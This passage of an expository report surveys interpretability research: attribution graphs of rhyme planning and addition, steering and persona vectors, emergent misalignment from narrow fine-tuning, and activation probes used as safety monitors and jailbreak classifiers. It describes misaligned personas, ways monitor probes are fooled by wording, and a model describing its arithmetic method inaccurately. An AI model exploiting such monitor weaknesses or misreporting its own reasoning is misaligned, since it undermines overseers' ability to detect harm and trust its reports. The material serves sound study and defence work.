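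The cross-layer design can also make the computation look shorter than it is. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but if the real model repeatedly strengthens "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" in turn, it no longer shows this.

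### Drawing the graph

With attention and normalisation frozen, one feature's direct influence on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

The weight is the sum over every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. For example, Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In made-up numbers, a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.6 to the "Texas" feature contributes 2.4 to that feature's input. If a "state" feature adds 0.8 and the error terms add 0.3, the total input is 3.5. The contributions always sum to the feature's input, so the graph accounts for all of it, though part may come from error terms.

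The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so an algorithm keeps only the nodes that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The graph also shows only active features, which is a problem when the important event is one feature keeping another inactive. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, which an ordinary graph of a correct answer would omit.

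A pruned graph may still contain hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features by hand. They do this partly because individual features can be too specific. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completed with "during", no single feature was active on all of them. The groups are easier to follow, but another researcher might group the features differently.

### Checking the graph in the original model

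Since the graph describes a substitute model, the team tests the graph's predictions in the original model. They usually suppress a group of features by reversing the sign of its activations. In the Dallas example, suppressing the "Texas" features and activating features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic, because the intervention method holds the MLP outputs fixed within a chosen range of layers, and features inside that range can only change in the way the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence. The published tests are also somewhat easy to pass, since Ameisen and colleagues kept attention frozen during interventions and usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

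Broader tests gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When the team disturbed both the corrected substitute and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they found only a small part of the mechanism. The published examples all come from that quarter, so they can't be used to estimate how often the mechanisms they show occur in Claude.

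### A rhyme chosen in advance

The rhyming prompt asks for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model improvised, producing one token at a time and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

In the graph, "rabbit" traces back to the newline token between the two lines. At that token, before Claude wrote the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then influenced the final word and some of the words before it. At "like", for instance, they promoted features for comparisons, which suit a line ending in "a starving rabbit".

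The interventions support this account:

- Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the newline made Claude end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it.
- Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while adding "green", a planning feature from another poem, affected the final word only at the newline. The same change at other tokens did nothing.
- In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

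After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Claude originally wrote about a peaceful night. When the intervention added "green," Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The earlier words in the new line also lead to "green," so the intervention did more than replace the last word.

This is strong evidence that Claude used a planned word in the carrot couplet. The test on 25 poems is weaker evidence about how often Claude plans, because a model may follow an inserted plan even when it would not have made its own. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

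### The search for planning in open models

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested the same couplet on Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller open model from Google. The paper counted a feature as planning only if it passed two tests. First, the feature had to promote a later word according to the logit lens. Second, suppressing the feature early had to change the next token, change at least one token on the way to that word, and remove the word itself.

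Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but no group of features passed both tests. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when "habit" was the next word, so the model seems to have improvised the rhyme. However, the team took its features from sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, so it could have missed a plan that attention heads carried.

The same model that improvised a rhyme did plan in some programming tasks. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which required the index "1" near the end of the command. A feature was already promoting "1" eight tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. After the team suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket without writing the "1" and failed the task's test. Across 60 tasks it could solve, the model both planned and improvised, sometimes within one answer.

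Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for rhyme planning in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activation at the newline. In the largest model of each family, these probes clearly outperformed probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

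To test whether the models used this information, they then replaced the activation at the newline with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line switched to the new rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, it switched up to 63% of the time. In every other model, the effect at the newline was close to zero, even where the probe had worked well, and the model kept relying on the last word of the first line. Probes alone would have suggested that all three large models had a plan at the newline.

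In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui found that five attention heads copy the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the newline. When they patched only the route through these heads, 57% of the lines switched rhyme, which is 90% of the 63% that switched when they replaced the whole activation. Patching any one head had no measurable effect. These results come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%.

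*What's the plan?* (2026) tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families by adding a vector at the newline or at the last word before it. According to Ma and Rui, the study found that most open models keep the relevant information at that last word.

The positive result in Gemma 3 27B is narrower than the one in Claude. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a switch, so their experiment shows that the newline carries the rhyme's sound but not that the model has already chosen a word. The negative results in the other models are also limited. Changing the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, but this would happen whether the model uses that word's position to plan or only reads from it at the end of the second line.

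Several interventions therefore support rhyme planning in one closed model, and something similar appears in one large open model, but not in every language model that can rhyme. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 70B is larger than Gemma 3 27B and showed no effect at the newline.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

For "calc: 36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several calculations running in parallel. One path estimates the sum roughly. Its features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. Another path computes the last digit. Its features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. A third path has intermediate precision. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, so the rough estimate only has to be accurate enough to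 pick 95, the closer one.

The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the model needs such an intermediate step. Suppose a feature applies a threshold to a sum of two inputs, p(a) from the first number and q(b) from the second. Then

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive. With a threshold of zero, a feature that is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, but features for particular pairs can feed into another feature that detects it.

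Interventions largely confirmed that the paths are separate. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made Claude answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones column. But suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the team warns against reading too much into the exact numbers.

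The same "6 + 9" feature was active in texts that contain no explicit addition, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This tests the feature better than another sum would, because the researchers predicted its effect in a very different setting.

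When the team asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. A graph for this longer conversation showed the same features as before. Claude does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit, as it said, but the graph shows a rough estimate of the whole sum instead of a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text and learned to do it separately. Engineers should therefore not treat a model's description of its method as evidence of the method.

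### Heuristics and circles

The parallel paths resemble a 2024 account by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons and described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". As Ameisen and colleagues summarise it, some neurons respond to properties of the inputs and others to properties of the result, such as its approximate size or its remainder after division. No single neuron computes the answer, but their combined effect favours it. The graph adds the connections between these heuristics, so Ameisen and colleagues call their version a "graph of heuristics".

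In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed a geometric account of how language models add. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines its position along a line with its positions on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number n is at an angle of 360° × n ÷ T, so numbers with the same remainder after division by T share a position. A model can add two numbers by adding their angles, much as one adds hours on a clock.

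For 36 + 59, the circles give:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | the sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | the sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | the last two digits are 95 |

The last circle alone isn't enough because the model doesn't represent angles exactly. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circle with period 2 rules out both because it separates odd numbers from even ones.

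IAIFI overstates the evidence when it describes the process as fully verified by interventions. Ameisen and colleagues point out that keeping only the helix preserves much, but not all, of the models' performance. They also found important features in their own graphs that circles don't describe, such as one for numbers starting with 95.

### The same addition for months

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) extends the circular account to questions such as "What month is six months after August?" According to the technical paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of their own and could answer by moving six steps around it.

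The best evidence comes from patching activations between the two kinds of question. Feucht and colleagues found the directions in activation space that carry the result of each task, then copied only that part of the activation. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from month questions into an addition prompt, the model answered with the sum before conversion to a month, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Even for month questions the model answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of the patches produced the correct sum, in this case 30. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

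Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. They form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86%. When Feucht and colleagues ablated just the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, as expected if these neurons help separate odd sums from even ones.

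The researchers could also set the sum to a chosen value by changing the positions on the circles, but only if they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. This suggests that later layers also use something besides the circles, and Goodfire acknowledges that its account is incomplete for this reason. The ablations are more convincing because they don't push the circles to unnatural sizes.

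*Algorithms in a real LLM*, a post on a personal website, reports finding the same six periods in layer 18 using its own code. The post reproduces the reading of the circles but not the ablations. Feucht and colleagues studied the full mechanism only in Llama 3.1 8B and warn that it may not generalise.

### Whether the accounts compete

The accounts mostly describe the same kind of computation at different levels. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" carries the same information as an angle of 180° on the circle with period 10. A neuron that is most active when the sum ends in 5 can both act as a heuristic and help represent that circle.

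One neuron in Llama shows how a circle can arise from something like an addition table. In questions about the time, one of its two input vectors responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Because the neuron multiplies the two responses, it responds to a particular pair of remainders, much as Claude's "6 + 9" feature responds to a pair of digits. The outputs of several such neurons add up to the correct angle on the circle. But for ordinary addition, the inputs of all 28 neurons respond to both numbers, so the comparison with a table is less exact.

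The accounts differ in how much regularity they predict. If a model adds angles, its responses to different sums should form evenly spaced families, and moving an angle should change the answer by a predictable amount. Memorised rules need not be so regular. The results in Llama favour the angle-adding account for much of the calculation, while the features for numbers starting with particular digits suggest that Claude also uses other rules. The evidence comes from different models, so each account could be right about the model it describes.

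### What outsiders can check

As with Claude 3 Sonnet, nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Readers can explore the published graphs, but they can't try new prompts, run their own interventions or train a second transcoder to see whether the same features appear. They also can't tell whether Gemma 2 2B's failure to plan a rhyme is due to a difference between the models or between the methods used to study them.

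On open models, outsiders can check much more. Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library for making attribution graphs, along with graphs it had not yet analysed. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the library in Anthropic's fellowship programme. According to its PyPI page, it calculates a graph, displays it and lets the user change features to test it. It works only on models that already have trained transcoders. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a public interpretability website.

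Goodfire tested the method on a task that researchers already partly understood. It trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small and compared the results with a known circuit for the year-completion task mentioned earlier.

The compute needed to build attribution graphs depends mainly on whether suitable transcoders already exist. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Using existing transcoders takes much less compute. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) has public code for its experiments on open models, which take about a day on one high-end chip, though the files need around three terabytes of storage. Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers can also build the graphs from ordinary neurons, which need no transcoder.

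### Using a graph in practice

An attribution graph gives an engineer a hypothesis about one output on one prompt. It is most useful when the output is surprising and has no obvious explanation to test, such as when a model gives a wrong answer despite having all the relevant facts. The carrot graph supports the hypothesis that features at the newline led to "rabbit". To claim that the model plans its poems, an engineer would need a sample of poems that weren't selected for having readable graphs.

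Before acting on a graph, an engineer should:

- check how much of the influence on the output comes from error terms, and look for another method if they dominate
- use activation patching on attention heads if the answer depends on which part of the prompt the model attends to
- write down the feature groups and the expected effect of changing them before running the intervention
- run the intervention in the original model with attention free to change, and compare it with an equally strong change to unrelated features
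- repeat the test on paraphrases and on new prompts of the same kind.

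## Steering a model along a concept direction

The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku's features tested explanations of single outputs. Steering uses a similar intervention to change how a model behaves in general. An engineer adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. The vector can be the direction of an SAE feature, but the usual method doesn't need an SAE.

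### A vector from two averages

The engineer collects texts that show a trait and comparable texts that don't, and records the residual stream at one layer for each. If h⁺ stands for the activations with the trait and h⁻ for those without it, the steering vector is the difference of means:

w = (average of h⁺) − (average of h⁻)

While the model writes, the engineer replaces each activation h at that layer with

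h′ = h + αw,

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

Suppose activations have only two numbers. Two texts with the trait have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6). Two texts without it have activations (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). Then w, the difference between the averages, is (3, 4). With α = 1, a new activation of (2, 1) becomes (5, 5), close to the texts with the trait. With α = 3, it becomes (11, 13), far from all four examples, and later layers may handle it badly.

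The vector w includes every systematic difference between the two sets, so if the polite texts are also longer than the rude ones, w will partly represent length. Contrastive activation addition, a common version of the method, reduces this problem by pairing each question with two answers, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with its alternatives on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each model. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the automatic labels of public SAE features. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept. Half were responses GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept, and half were the model's own ordinary responses.

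The model then had to follow everyday instructions while including the concept in its answer. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f). Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any score makes the overall score zero. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

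| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning a small edit to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning small additions to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
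| Direction of a linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Prompting improved greatly with the larger model, while steering with a difference of means did not. The probe's direction detected concepts almost exactly as well as the difference of means but was less than half as good at steering, so good detection does not guarantee good steering. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak SAE result partly to the automatic labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

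Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced those labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features in Gemma 2 9B that were active on posts with a given tag, filtered the matches by an estimate of each feature's effect on the output, and kept the best 50. With these features and labels, steering scored about as well on several forums as LoRA had in *AxBench*. But prompting also scored higher with the new labels and still beat steering.

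SAEs moved up the ranking, but the top didn't change. How far they moved is hard to measure, because the LoRA score comes from the original concepts, while the new ones are popular topics already known to have a matching feature. The rise in prompting scores suggests the new concepts were also easier. Jørgensen and Hansen say that *AxBench* used a single steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept. Better labels and better-chosen features are therefore the more likely reasons for the improvement. The selected features steered better than random ones even under their old labels.

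### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the difference of means for character traits and called the results persona vectors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The model answers questions under instructions that call for the trait or its opposite, and the vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

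Other researchers have since applied the method to more models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) built vectors for four personas, including "evil" and "sycophantic", in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish versions saved throughout its training. It used 100 responses per persona, generated by combining 20 prompts with five wordings of the instruction.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found limits to steering in two open models. Steering worked for some traits, but the models already showed others by default, and for a third group the standard method couldn't extract a usable vector. A vector from a related fine-tuned model could still steer a trait in the third group, so a failed extraction doesn't prove that the model lacks the trait. Combining two vectors also caused interference when both traits were steerable. The method transfers between models,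 but engineers can't assume that they can turn every trait up or down.

### Directions behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied it in OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They ran an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model before and after fine-tuning, picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen, and steered with each.

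The most effective feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In both cases the team kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined. It led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. Other features also mattered, including one for satire that did increase factual errors.

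Using a difference of means, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a similar two-way effect in open models. Directions of this kind also partly determine whether a model refuses a request.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the SAE analysis in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers made 17 to 35% of responses misaligned. In all four models, it strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant.

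The team selected about 30 features per model by their labels, and a fifth of these caused misalignment in the aligned models. The strongest feature produced a misalignment rate of 62%, higher than fine-tuning had. As a control, the team steered with 50 random features per model from the same pool of strongly changed features. In the three models with reported averages, the random features averaged 0.06 to 0.20% misalignment, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the selected ones. Subtracting a feature lowered misalignment to about 1% in the best cases, but how strongly a feature caused misalignment didn't predict how well subtracting it worked. How much fine-tuning had changed a feature didn't predict how strongly it could cause misalignment either. Most of the features that changed the most seemed unrelated to alignment and tracked things such as the structure of a conversation.

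 Most of the features that changed the most had no apparent connection to alignment and tracked things such as the structure of a conversation.

These results support a shared pattern across models, but only at the level of feature types, since a vector from Llama has no meaning in Gemma's activation space. Fine-tuned versions of the same model can be compared directly. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Soligo and colleagues had reported cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between misalignment directions from different training data. Li and colleagues found that this depends on the format of the data:

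| Base model | Training data of the two fine-tuned versions | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | bad medical advice, unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | bad medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | bad medical advice, the same tastes written as code | −0.12 |

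In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, 4.48% of responses were misaligned. Ablating that model's own misalignment direction cut this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. This is one test on one model, but it shows that ablating a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned version doesn't always reduce misalignment in another.

The OpenAI result is compatible with this one. A difference of means adds up everything that fine-tuning changed, so two vectors can point in different directions even if both contain a smaller shared part, such as a toxic persona. The components involved also overlap somewhat. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, and three of the top five were the same in every version. Activations from these heads could partly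 replace one another across versions.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can work on average and still fail on many inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reported that the effect varies greatly between inputs and that some vectors stop working after reasonable changes to the prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on Llama-2-7B-chat with 36 datasets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering lowered the logit of the desired answer relative to the other answer for about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

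They also built each vector from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a supplied answer. The formats worked about equally well on average, but vectors for the same behaviour built from different formats had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Too few examples can't explain these differences, because repeated samples of 200 or more examples in one format gave nearly identical vectors.

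Steering worked better when the differences between paired activations in the training examples pointed the same way, and when the activations with and without the behaviour were clearly separated along the steering vector. An engineer can check both properties before steering the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

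Mislabelled examples shorten the steering vector. If 30% of the texts in each set from the two-number example have the wrong label, the difference of means shrinks on average to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of its proper length, from (3, 4) to (1.2, 1.6), but keeps its direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found that a wrong length can harm steering even if the direction is right, though tuning the strength can repair nearly all of this damage. Examples of some other behaviour are worse because they turn the vector towards that behaviour.

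### Losses at higher strengths

In *AxBench*, raising the steering strength made the model worse at following instructions under every steering method. At the earlier layers, the score for including the concept also eventually fell.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) links the loss of coherence to a loss of accuracy in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Responses with coherence scores near 1 were correct 30 to 35% of the time, compared with 70 to 90% for those with a score of 5. The correlation across individual responses was moderate, about 0.30 in both models, so a coherent answer can still be wrong. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) reports that, under stress tests, a vector can keep pushing activations in the intended direction without producing the intended behaviour. Engineers therefore need to test the outputs, including on tasks unrelated to the trait.

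### Influence on a behaviour and the model's own concept

If adding a vector reliably makes a model more sycophantic, the vector influences sycophancy. Calling the vector the model's concept of sycophancy is a much stronger claim, because it means that the unmodified model uses that direction to represent sycophancy.

The seven prompt formats show why the first claim doesn't establish the second. Suppose later layers respond only to the second number of a two-number activation. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, 4) then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only (−9 + 16) ÷ 25 = 0.28. Both work, but neither points in the direction that the later layers respond to, (0, 1). *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gives a practical case in which ready-made persona vectors rivalled vectors built specifically to control sycophancy.

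The stronger claim, that a direction is the model's concept of a trait, needs evidence from the model's ordinary behaviour. The direction should become active when the trait appears without steering, and ablating it should remove the trait across varied prompts, while ablating random directions should not. The toxic persona feature meets part of this standard, since it was more active in misaligned models and subtracting it reduced their misalignment. But other features also caused misalignment, each in its own way, so the toxic persona feature is better described as one contributor than as GPT-4o's concept of misalignment.

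### When to use a prompt instead

Prompting is a better first choice than steering when an engineer can describe the desired behaviour in words and the model follows instructions well. It ranked first in *AxBench* and the 2026 reply, needs no access to activations and has no steering strength to tune. If users can talk the model out of its instructions, or the behaviour has to hold without a long prompt, fine-tuning is the next thing to try. Even Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAEs, call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

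Ordinary training worked well even for emergent misalignment, where steering has some of its best results. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after 35 training steps only 0.1% of its responses were misaligned. Steering is more useful for testing whether a direction has the effect its label describes, or for controlling a trait when prompts fail and retraining isn't practical. In the second case, the engineer should compare the vector with a good prompt and with a random vector of the same length, and measure both the average change and the number of inputs on which the trait shifts the wrong way.

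## Probes as monitors and in tests before release

A linear probe measures how far a model's activations point along a direction, without pushing them along it as steering does. Google and Anthropic now use probes to watch for dangerous requests while a model runs, and other researchers are testing whether probes can detect when a model is lying.

### A weighted sum and a threshold

Let xⱼ be the activation at token j of a text with n tokens, taken from one layer. A common kind of linear probe gives the text the score

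s = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) ÷ n + b

and raises an alarm if s is above a threshold τ. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b. The developer chooses τ, and a higher value gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

In a made-up example, w is (2, −1), b is −1 and τ is 0. Two tokens with activations (3, 1) and (1, 2) have weighted sums of 5 and 0, which average 2.5. Adding b gives a score of 1.5, which is above τ, so the probe raises an alarm.

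Probes add little computation because they read activations that the model already computes to write its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

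As with the rhyme probes, a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that being able to detect deception doesn't always mean being able to control it.

A monitor can work even if the model does not use the direction, as long as the direction and the property keep occurring together. They may stop doing so when the inputs change.

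### Conversations with a lot at stake

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as those involving medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, using activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on six quite different datasets. On average, the best probes ranked a high-stakes conversation above a low-stakes one more than 91% of the time.

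The probes detected high-stakes conversations about as well as monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute. Larger monitors did better. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model monitor caught 55%.

Hand-written prompts revealed some of the cues the probe relied on. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not after the team deleted the word "emergency". Humour or respectable wording, as in "responsible money laundering", could lower a dangerous request's score. GPT-4o had labelled the data, so the probe may also have learned to match how GPT-4o labels high stakes.

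Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved its performance noticeably. With more examples, the probe outperformed the best prompted language model.

### Ten thousand alerts for ninety harmful requests

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its probe detects 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The probe then flags 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

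| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 0.9% of the alerts are correct. If the service refused every flagged request, it would turn away 111 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.009%.

The probe is still useful when a slower, more accurate classifier then examines only the 10,089 requests it flagged, about 1% of the total. If this classifier also detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, 81 correct alerts and about 100 false ones remain. However, the system now misses 19 harmful requests instead of 10.

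This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If the word "emergency" misleads both, the second stage will remove fewer of the false alarms. The second stage therefore needs to be more accurate than the first and to make different mistakes.

### The probe stage in Claude's safeguards

Anthropic uses this arrangement against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models as classifiers. It added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of ordinary conversations.

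In the newer system, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic for a month from December 2025, without letting it act on its decisions. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Out of a million requests, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, the million would include 100 harmful requests, so at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

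The team also paid people to attack this system and three earlier ones. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack extracted harmful detail on more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
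| Two language-model stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe's main benefit is that it uses less compute. Refusals were slightly lower with two language-model stages. The last system also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but one discovery is too few to show that it is safer, and the systems protected different versions of Claude.

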